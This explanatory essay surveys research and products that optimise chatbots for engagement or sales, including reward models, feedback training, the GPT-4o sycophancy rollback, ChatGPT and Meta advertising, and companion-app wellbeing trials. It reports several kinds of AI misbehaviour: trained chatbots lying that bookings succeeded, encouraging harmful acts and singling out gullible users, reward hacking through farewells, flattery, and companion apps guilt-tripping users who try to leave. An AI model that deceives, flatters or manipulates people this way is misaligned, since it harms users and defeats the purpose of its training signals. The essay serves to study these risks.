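A reward model of this kind needs many past conversations, but it keeps no record of individual users. In the main tests, it processed roughly the last 256 tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compared them with patterns from many users' conversations. The chatbot that writes the drafts stays the same.

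The patterns a reward model finds may be unhealthy. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined logs from users, some of whom had tens of thousands of messages. On average, conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message from either side expressing romantic interest as after other messages, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn romantic. A reward model does not distinguish correlation from cause, so if declarations of love tend to precede long conversations in its training data, it may give them high scores.

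The same method can be used to influence people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes "persuasion post-training", in which one model produces several candidate replies and a second model judges them. A car dealer would only have to change what the second model predicts, from whether the customer will reply to whether he will book a test drive.

### Changing the chatbot itself

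Reinforcement learning uses similar scores to change the chatbot itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. The developers give the model a prompt and have it write responses. They rate each response using one or more reward signals, then update the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. After many rounds, the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, reflect these preferences, and it no longer needs a reward model to choose among drafts.

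This kind of training takes far more computing power than a prompt or a bandit. In one Meta project, each round used 256 specialised processors for one to two days. The trained model has no record of the people whose reactions shaped it unless the product stores their data separately. But their reactions still affect the answers it gives everyone who uses it afterwards, including people who never rated an answer.

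Training on users' reactions also gives the model a reason of sorts to influence those reactions, because a reply that wins approval by misleading the user earns the same reward as one that deserves it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this could go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers built four kinds of situation:

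- In therapy-style conversations, users described a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In a booking task, the software for reserving a ticket failed, but users could not see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.
- Some users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
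- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly even with extreme opinions.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, but the simulated users had been designed to reward them. Most real people would presumably object to a therapist who recommended drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only some users were susceptible. Even when just 2% were, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice.

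Training reinforces the use of any clue that separates users who reward different responses. If 98 of 100 users reward a warning and two reward encouragement, a chatbot that warns everyone collects 98 thumbs up, while one that can tell the two groups apart collects all 100. In the experiment, the clues were in the users' background descriptions, which presented the susceptible users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the researchers removed the explicit statement that these users were gullible.

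The obvious remedies worked poorly. The researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but harmful behaviour fell only a little. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead used the subtler tactic of trying to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

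Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not detect the damage. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on them as it had before training. Adding safety data improved scores on such tests but did not make the therapy conversations much safer.

The experiment had no human participants, and conversations lasted at most two turns. The researchers call their set-up for advice on harmful actions unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can produce when some users reward bad behaviour, but not how many real users reward it.

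### Thumbs up for GPT-4o

About six months later, OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which some 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, and by OpenAI's account it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

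In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account on 2 May, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

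OpenAI blames the ratings only in part. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In some cases, stored memories of a user made the flattery worse, though the company had no evidence that this happened generally. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so exactly how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

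The checks before release failed in a way that resembles the simulations. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had reacted well. An A/B test of whether people like a model is unlikely to detect flattery, since flattery is one reason they like it. OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics looked good.

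### What later tests with real users found

Meta's researchers have since published more detailed evidence on training with real reactions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They trained a reward model to predict when users would attach a heart emoji to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot, and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety. When hearts had a small weight in the training, users gave 9.7% more of them than before. With a weight three times as large, they gave 28% more. Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase meant about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100.

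The chatbot became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the large one. It also began to say goodbye too often, sometimes when the user had only just said hello. The word "bye" appeared in 0.7% of replies originally and in 2.8% after training with the large weight. Users often leave a heart as they sign off, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one, and training therefore made the chatbot use the word more. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score through such a shortcut rather than by doing what the score was meant to measure.

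This supports one part of the 2024 simulations, because a chatbot did learn to game real people's feedback. But the trick was mostly harmless, and it discouraged long conversations. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, whereas the companion chatbots that users complained about ended every turn with one. Training on hearts rewards farewells rather than the questions that training on replies rewards, so training on user feedback does not always teach a chatbot to keep people talking.

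Nie and colleagues, the team behind Meta's AI characters, came to distrust such signals for reinforcement learning. They found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so a model trained to predict a thumbs-up favours flattery. They connect this with the sycophancy problem in ChatGPT. Users also tend to reward the final answer rather than the clarifying question that made it possible, which favours long replies over useful questions.

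For reinforcement learning, the team therefore relied mainly on paid annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. It used predictions of users' behaviour only to select training examples. The objective was still engagement, but it was harder to game. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after the launch raised engagement. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much active users engaged with them. These gains can't be compared directly with Chai's, because the companies measured different things and started from different chatbots.

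The one failure, version 12, shows what happens when training follows a reward model too closely. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, well above the usual range. But real users' engagement fell by 2.9%, and the number of emojis in the replies rose sharply. The team now treats such a high figure as a warning sign and aims to keep it below 65%.

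The most disturbing simulation result, the different treatment of a susceptible 2%, is harder to check. Company-wide averages can't rule it out, because harm to so few people would barely move them. The hidden-goal tests by Jiang and colleagues offer partial support, since most models exploited a customer's distress or money trouble without being specially trained to. Yet these models were less likely to exploit customers who admitted knowing little, so a chatbot won't necessarily single out the people who seem easiest to fool.

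### Influence that nobody planned

In all three cases, the developers chose a score, and training produced behaviour that raised it but that nobody had asked for. OpenAI's model flattered users, and Meta's chatbot said goodbye to people who had just arrived. Williams and colleagues expected bad behaviour and created users who would reward it, but they never instructed the model to lie about bookings or to look for gullible people.

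The same could happen to an honest car dealer who trains a sales chatbot to get as many replies as possible. Some buyers might answer at length whenever a message makes them worry about the brakes on their current car. Training would then favour such messages, especially for buyers who mention that they are anxious, although the dealer had asked only for livelier conversations. The definition of manipulation is disputed, so it is unclear whether this counts when nobody intended it. Someone investigating a complaint might find nothing suspicious in the system prompt. A suspicious reply would not prove that the dealer had ordered it either, because in the hidden-goal tests the open-source models sometimes pushed customers towards the option they did not normally recommend even when no operator had asked them to.

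## Which products adapt conversations for engagement or sales today?

In late 2026, the best-documented commercial adaptation is in the advertisements companies choose based on AI conversations, rather than in the chatbot's own replies. OpenAI shows ChatGPT users advertisements that match what they are discussing, and Meta uses conversations with its chatbot to choose advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI is also testing chatbots that speak for an advertiser, which are much closer to the car pitch.

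### Advertisements under ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. People on the Free and low-cost Go plans may see ads, but OpenAI does not show them to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. The ads normally appear below the answer, with a label.

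EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT selects advertisements when, for example, someone asks which small cars accelerate fastest. Software turns the conversation into search queries to find advertisements that might fit, while a language model also picks candidates based on the chat. Further checks remove unsuitable advertisements, and an auction decides which one appears and what it costs.

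OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, calls this a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a simple version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a sports-car maker bids $3 per click and a van maker bids $5. While the man asks about acceleration, the sports car has a relevance of 0.8 and the van 0.3. The sports car wins by 2.4 to 1.5, and its maker pays 1.5/0.8, or about $1.88, if he clicks. Then he asks whether three child seats fit in the back. The sports car's relevance falls to 0.2 and the van's rises to 0.9, so the van wins by 4.5 to 0.6, at about 67 cents per click, even though neither company has changed its bid.

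Since the launch, OpenAI has become more explicit about the role of money in ranking advertisements. In February, its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said the most relevant advertisement would be shown first. By October, its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, listed advertisers' bids alongside relevance. Unless users turn personalisation off, the system can also draw on their past chats, saved memories and reactions to earlier advertisements. Users who turn it off still see advertisements chosen to fit the current chat.

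MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported in August that some ads in ChatGPT had nothing to do with the conversation. OpenAI bars ads from appearing near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company's checks are also meant to keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations. Those checks need software that recognises when a user is vulnerable, and a less scrupulous company could use such software to find vulnerable people.

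### Can an advertiser change the answer?

OpenAI says that advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" what ChatGPT writes. However, the advertisements themselves can adapt. According to EconoTimes, a separate model writes a neutral introduction for each one. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24 that OpenAI is also introducing a feature that adjusts the advertiser's wording to the conversation. Someone who has been asking about acceleration might therefore see an advertisement that mentions horsepower, but the answer above it should be the same as it would be without a sponsor.

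This description of the separation comes from OpenAI itself. Outsiders could test part of it by asking the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements, but they would not detect a change to the model that affected everyone.

Sponsors' material may also appear in AI answers without the sponsors buying an advertisement from the AI company. *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, from the British advertising trade body IPA, describes an experiment in which TIME publishes machine-readable articles for AI systems and lets brands pay to include information. Perplexity, an AI search company, has reportedly blocked the sponsored material from influencing its models. If a chatbot did use it, the "sponsored" label could disappear when the model condensed the article into a recommendation. Keeping the advertising software separate would not prevent this, because the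 paid material would arrive as an ordinary source.

### What OpenAI says it optimises for

OpenAI says it optimises answers for helpfulness and promises, "We don't optimize for time spent." Advertising still gives it a financial interest in longer conversations, since every answer is another place for an advertisement. Free users can switch advertisements off, but they then get fewer messages a day. Even if OpenAI keeps its promise, time spent could rise as a side effect of other changes. Outsiders also can't see the scores OpenAI uses in training.

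The advertising system does have commercial goals. Advertisers can set it to optimise for clicks or for "conversions", which are actions such as a purchase. They can also send OpenAI data on conversions, which is much stronger evidence of buying than any attention signal. The system can then learn which advertisements led to a sale as well as which ones people looked at.

OpenAI has publicised some early results from its measurement partners. In one of these, WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per customer attributed to ChatGPT advertisements than its average for search advertising. Attribution credits an advertisement with a sale, but some of those customers might have joined anyway. OpenAI also chose which results to publicise.

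All four steps of the feedback loop are therefore documented for the advertisements. OpenAI shows an ad, records what the user discusses and whether they click or buy, uses this to choose the next ad, and repeats the process. OpenAI expressly denies that sponsors influence ChatGPT's own answers.

Anthropic, by contrast, has decided to keep advertising out of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and ran Super Bowl commercials to publicise this. It presents Claude as a place for focus and trust. Having no advertisers removes one reason to prolong a conversation or favour a product, but a company still benefits when subscribers keep coming back.

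### Meta's chats and Meta's advertisements

Meta uses what people tell its chatbot to choose advertisements in its other apps. In *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta*, Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use text and voice conversations with its AI features to personalise posts and advertisements. In Meta's example, a user chats about hiking and later sees advertisements for hiking boots. The user might not realise that the two are connected.

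Meta says it does not use conversations about topics such as health, religion, politics and sexual orientation to show people advertisements. Users can block particular advertisers or see less of a topic, but when MacRumors (2025) examined the policy, they could not opt out of having their AI chats used. Meta's list of examples does not include money trouble or loneliness, though either could make a person easier to exploit.

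Android Authority's *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* reported in mid-2026 that Meta would use people's activity outside its apps to personalise their conversations with its chatbot. Users can turn this personalisation off, but Meta will still collect the data. If they leave it on, someone who has spent the afternoon on car websites might find that the chatbot's replies already reflect that search.

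Meta has announced that it detects interests in a conversation and adjusts what users see elsewhere, but this does not establish that Meta AI changes its replies to sell a sponsor's product.

Meta's newer product, Muse, launched in September 2026, is a personal agent that can do tasks such as sending emails and buying things. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. Shopping was its most common use. More than a quarter of users shopped with it, and their average purchase was over $200.

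Zuckerberg plans to keep Muse free for most people and charge businesses a fee on the transactions it helps with. Shoppers may be glad to have Muse make a purchase for them, but the fee creates a conflict of interest. If two shops sell the same roof rack and only one pays Meta, Meta earns more when Muse buys from that shop, even if the other is cheaper. This is not evidence of bias, since the fee need not distort Muse's advice and Zuckerberg did not tell investors that Muse would favour businesses that pay.

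Muse users will be able to choose whether to connect it to ad personalisation, which gives them more control than Meta gave users of its ordinary chatbot. Zuckerberg spoke about engagement very differently from OpenAI. He presented it as a sign of success, telling investors that about 25% of people who had set up Muse used it on any given day and that engagement per person in Meta AI had more than doubled since April.

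### Why companions want people to return

How much a company gains from long conversations with its companion chatbot depends partly on how it makes money. Each extra message can give a company that sells advertising another chance to show an ad. If users pay a flat monthly subscription, an extra hour of conversation adds to the computing bill and brings in no revenue that month, so the company benefits only if that hour makes the user more likely to renew.

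Longer conversations and better retention can conflict. The reward model that lengthened Chai's conversations most had the worst user retention of the three. A subscription business would therefore avoid it, though an advertising business might want it. A subscription business may still care about long sessions, either as an early sign of attachment or because a user who has stopped talking is likely to cancel.

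Chai's 2023 paper documents all four steps of the loop, but it is too old to show how the app works now. Meta's more recent work on AI characters documents the same steps across successive versions of the chatbot. Both companies said engagement was a goal, and neither described a sponsor telling the character what to sell.

When the maker of a companion app has not published its methods, the evidence comes from users' complaints and from audits of how the app responds when someone says goodbye. These sources don't show what the maker trained the chatbot to do.

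A chatbot that can send the first message has another way to increase return visits. PaRT, the research chatbot that starts conversations based on a profile of the user, shows that this is technically possible. A message asking how a job interview went could be welcome, but the same message could also be timed to reach someone who has started using the app less.

### Chatbots that speak for the seller

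OpenAI's Sponsored Agents are the closest of these products to the car pitch. OpenAI announced a test with selected American advertisers on 16 September 2026 in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with a chatbot sponsored by the advertiser. OpenAI says the user can tell the chatbot what matters to them, ask further questions and follow a link to the advertiser's website (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). OpenAI labels the sponsored conversation and keeps it separate from the user's ChatGPT conversation.

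The set-up gives the advertiser considerable control. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI tests a ChatGPT ad format* (2026) described an early version that Juozas Kaziukenas found in OpenAI's advertising software in the summer. OpenAI first reads the advertiser's website and builds a profile of the business, including the questions its customers often ask. The advertiser then adds its own instructions, a list of products, tools for fetching live data and forms for collecting customers' details. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* likewise described an agent that answers questions, recommends products and gathers sales leads. The version OpenAI announced in September may differ.

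A car maker could use tools like these to run the text version of the pitch without building any software. It would instruct the agent to ask what the customer wants from a car and recommend a model from the product list.

The product is designed to influence people, since businesses pay for the agent to win customers. The other steps are partly documented. The agent receives the customer's messages and answers follow-up questions, so it can detect interests and adjust to them over several turns. Public descriptions do not establish that it monitors signs of waning interest, changes tactics when a customer hesitates or learns from earlier sales which arguments work. OpenAI lets advertisers optimise campaigns for conversions, but this controls how advertisements are delivered and is not evidence that the agent's replies are optimised in the same way.

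In the hidden-goal tests by Jiang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol was the only model that almost never steered customers when told to. How a Sponsored Agent behaves could therefore depend heavily on which model it uses and what OpenAI lets advertisers put in the instructions.

Unlike the man in the coffeehouse, the user of a Sponsored Agent has clicked on an advertisement and can see a label, so he knows that a business is behind the conversation. He may not know that the seller has given the agent instructions, or what they are.

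Other companies offer similar tools. According to the IPA, Meta's Business Agent lets businesses run personalised experiences for their customers. Seer Interactive's *What Marketers Should Know About AI in the Ecommerce & Advertising Landscape* (2026) describes brand agents that act as shopping assistants on a company's own website. A car dealer could use such an assistant to answer questions about boot space at midnight, which many customers would find useful. Both accounts are evidence that these products are on offer, but not that they increase sales or change the subject when a customer loses interest.

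### No camera in the documented sales pitch

None of these companies describes a consumer product that uses the customer's gaze, facial expression or pulse to steer a sales conversation, but a company could use such a system without announcing it.

On 5 November 2026, Meta began giving Muse a voice and an optional animated avatar, which "reacts while you talk, so you can tell it's following along". The avatar's gestures show the user that Muse is listening, but they are not evidence that Muse measures the user's attention. Rijo (2026) notes in *Meta's Muse gains voice and avatars in the US* that Meta's announcement does not explain what happens to the recordings or whether they are connected to advertising.

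Meta plans to bring these voice conversations to its AI glasses. It would then have a talking shopping agent, a device worn on the face and a fee for each sale. To reproduce Rosenberg's coffeehouse pitch, it would still have to measure the wearer's attention and let a sponsor use the result to choose what the agent says next.

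## Does holding a user's attention serve the user?

Companies have a reasonable argument for treating engagement as a sign of satisfied users. Users can close the window whenever they like, so if they stay, they presumably value the conversation more than the other things they could be doing. A change that makes people stay longer has therefore probably made the chatbot better for them. Economists call this kind of reasoning revealed preference, because it infers what people want from what they choose.

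The argument also helps avoid condescension. An outsider might call an hour with a companion chatbot wasted even though the person who spent it thought it was the best part of the day. The inference is also sometimes plainly right. A car buyer who gets clear answers about running costs may ask more questions than one who gets vague answers, and the longer conversation is then more useful. The argument's weak point is its assumption that people stay only as long as they want to.

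### Crisps and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the problem with a party guest who absent-mindedly eats most of a bowl of crisps. A kind host notices and refills it, but the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a company that, like the host, means well. It cares only about its users' welfare but can observe only their behaviour, and they show that it can still make users worse off.

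Their model describes someone scrolling through posts or videos, but it can be applied to a chatbot by counting each reply as one item. The user has a reflective side, which weighs another reply against other uses of the time, and an impulsive side, which reacts only to the reply on the screen. If that reply appeals to the impulsive side, the user carries on without considering whether to stop. The model needs four numbers:

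- v is the average value of a reply while the user still benefits from the conversation.
- W is the value of what the user would otherwise do in that time.
- q is the chance, after each reply, that the user still has something to gain from another.
- p is the chance that a reply appeals to the impulsive side, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A conversation then has two parts. The first lasts until the user has got everything they came for. This takes 1/(1 − q) replies on average, and each one leaves the user better off by v − W. The second part lasts for as long as impulse keeps the user there, which is p/(1 − p) replies on average. These replies bring no benefit, and each costs the user W. Together:

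expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the company makes its chatbot increasingly moreish without changing anything else.

| Moreishness (p) | Average length in replies | User's net welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 10 | 0 |

Conversations double in length while the benefit to the user falls to zero. Beyond this point, the user expects to be worse off for starting a conversation and stays away. The company's engagement figures would rise steadily and then collapse without warning.

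Now suppose the company leaves p at 0 and makes the chatbot useful for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9. The average conversation again grows from 5 replies to 10, but this time the user's welfare doubles too. The company can't distinguish the two cases by conversation length. In the car pitch, the buyer might stay because the chatbot tells him useful things about insurance and fuel, or because each reply ends by hinting at a surprising fact about the engine.

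A livelier reply can be both more moreish and more enjoyable. Kleinberg and colleagues analyse a case in which the two qualities rise together. As they rise, the user's welfare can increase at first, but it eventually falls while conversations keep getting longer. A company that maximises length therefore goes past the point where the user benefits most, and again leaves the user with no gain.

A defender of engagement could dispute some of the model's assumptions. The model treats the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones, but someone who planned an early night may be right to enjoy a late conversation instead. It also assumes that users can judge fairly well whether a visit will be worthwhile. If so, a return visit is evidence of some benefit, and retention is a better measure than length. The two measures can diverge, as they did in Chai's tests.

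A third assumption of the model is that the items do not change in response to the user. This fits a chatbot badly, because a chatbot can become more tempting just as the user is about to leave.

### After the goodbye

People talking to a chatbot sometimes say when they want to stop, which people scrolling through videos rarely do. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oguz-Uguralp and Kaan-Uguralp examined how companion apps respond. In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving. The researchers then audited six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. In each of 200 short conversations per app, they waited until the chatbot had replied four times, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the response.

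Two people independently sorted the 1,200 responses and identified six tactics:

- suggesting that the user was leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user would miss
- implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot
- pressing the user to answer a question
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm

Across five of the apps, 37% of responses (374 of 1,000) used at least one of these tactics. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, which its makers designed for mental health and wellness, used none in 200 attempts, and including it lowers the overall rate to 31%. Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without using these tactics, but one app isn't enough to establish that its wellness purpose is the reason.

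Some summaries of the paper give 43% instead of 37%, apparently from an earlier version. A summary from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), gives the rate as "over one-third", so 37% appears to be the current figure.

De Freitas and his co-authors tested whether the tactics work in three experiments in May and June 2025. The abstract gives a total of 3,300 American adults, although the analysed samples add up to 3,458. In the first experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a companion chatbot built on GPT-4 and then sent a farewell. The researchers randomly assigned each person a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. They received a small bonus for the extra time but weren't told about it in advance.

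In a later experiment, 1,137 people only read such an exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the two experiments.

| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
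| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer than a neutral reply did. The claim that engagement rose "up to 14x" comes from the tactic of hinting at one more thing, which raised messages per person from 0.23 to 3.60. The multiple is large because people who received a neutral reply hardly ever wrote again. In absolute terms, the hint added about three messages and 82 seconds per person.

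Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, participants who received the hint rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with about 51 after a neutral farewell, but expected to enjoy continuing no more than the others did. Whether they had already talked to the chatbot for five minutes or 15 made no difference. The more forceful replies made people angry, and angrier participants wrote more messages, presumably to tell the chatbot off, but did not stay longer. Of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75% included the person saying again that they wanted to leave, and 43% included a polite response, such as one participant's reassurance that the chatbot had been "more than enough".

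The evidence for why people stayed is weaker than the evidence that they stayed. The researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the emotions, which participants reported afterwards. The participants were also all paid adults talking to a chatbot they had not used before. Someone who has confided in the same companion chatbot for a year might respond more strongly to pleading messages, or might have learned to ignore them.

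The risk of annoying users probably deters companies from the crudest tactics, but it may not deter them from subtler ones. Readers of the arm-grabbing reply were much more inclined to abandon the app, warn others about it and think the company deserved to be sued. The hint at one more thing, which kept people longest, did not significantly increase any of these reactions. Participants did rate the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply, and the HBS AI Institute adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation if they perceive an intention to manipulate them. Still, a company that watched only its engagement figures and complaints would have no reason to stop using the hint.

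### What a month of conversation does

An extra minute and a half after saying goodbye is a small loss. Harm to wellbeing would matter more, and several research teams have looked for it in longer trials. The effects of assigning people to use a chatbot need to be kept separate from outcomes among people who choose to use it a lot.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

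People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% longer than the 4.4 minutes for people who typed. Part of the difference may be that listening takes longer than reading. The researchers first reported that the voices also made people slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot. The effect on loneliness was tiny, with a coefficient of at most 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, and it came from an analysis that adjusted for time spent. That adjustment can bias the result when the assigned voice affects how long people talk. The revised paper reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. The engaging voice therefore increased use without detectable benefit or harm.

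Participants who chose to talk more ended the month lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the team adjusted for their starting levels. The coefficients for daily use were again small, at 0.03 for loneliness and 0.10 for emotional dependence, which the team measured on a scale from 1 to 5. Because participants chose how much to talk, heavy use may not have caused these outcomes. For example, someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

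A longer study did not settle whether using chatbots for company leads to loneliness or the other way round. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured emotional isolation with a single question, increased use of chatbots for company predicted more loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection.

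Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how companion-like behaviour affects users. They adjusted the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available Meta model, to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. The team randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each, and participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

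In the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with a warm version were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in future AI companionship, again by about 6 points. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a divergence between "wanting" and "liking", a pattern psychologists know from addiction. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, and estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, there would be one more such person.

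None of this produced a measurable change in wellbeing. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). The trial was large enough to rule out all but small average effects over four weeks.

These results weaken the case for return visits as a measure of benefit. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people come back because they correctly expect to gain. If wanting can grow while liking fades, they may keep coming back even as they gain less. The experiment doesn't quite prove this, because participants had to talk every weekday and the researchers measured wanting mainly through self-reports. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot.

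Participants liked the moderately warm version best and were put off by the warmest. The team estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the most appealing level of warmth.

### Compared with no chatbot at all

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but this could have been due to the season. Everyone in the trial was given a chatbot, so the results can be used to compare chatbot designs but not to tell whether people would be better off without one.

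Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked one group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that they found the conversations pleasant. Fréget suggested to her that such conversations may prolong brooding and leave people less inclined to go out or call someone.

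This is the strongest evidence that pleasant conversations with AI can leave people worse off, because random assignment means the result can't be explained by lonely people seeking out chatbots. But a sample of this size can reveal average changes too small for any one person to notice. The participants also talked about personal matters every day because researchers asked them to, which may suit people less well than talking when they feel the need.

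Other experiments found benefits, especially over short periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), co-written by the lead researcher of the farewell study, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, attributes the relief to a sense of being heard. It also describes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness-oriented companion reported better emotional and general wellbeing than students who were not given it.

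People can feel relief after a conversation and still be lonelier after a month. Kirk and colleagues observed a similar pattern within one trial. The warm versions improved people's mood by 2.5 points out of 100 immediately after a conversation, but this advantage faded over the weeks.

Whether a chatbot serves the user also depends on what it replaces. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week experiment there with 296 first-year students. Each day, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence in a journal. According to 404 Media, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups. The comparison somewhat favoured texting a student, because the paired students had met briefly in person and it is unclear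 whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. But the result suggests that a user loses more by spending an hour with a companion chatbot if they could have spent it with a person than if they would have spent it alone.

### Tutors that notice a lapse

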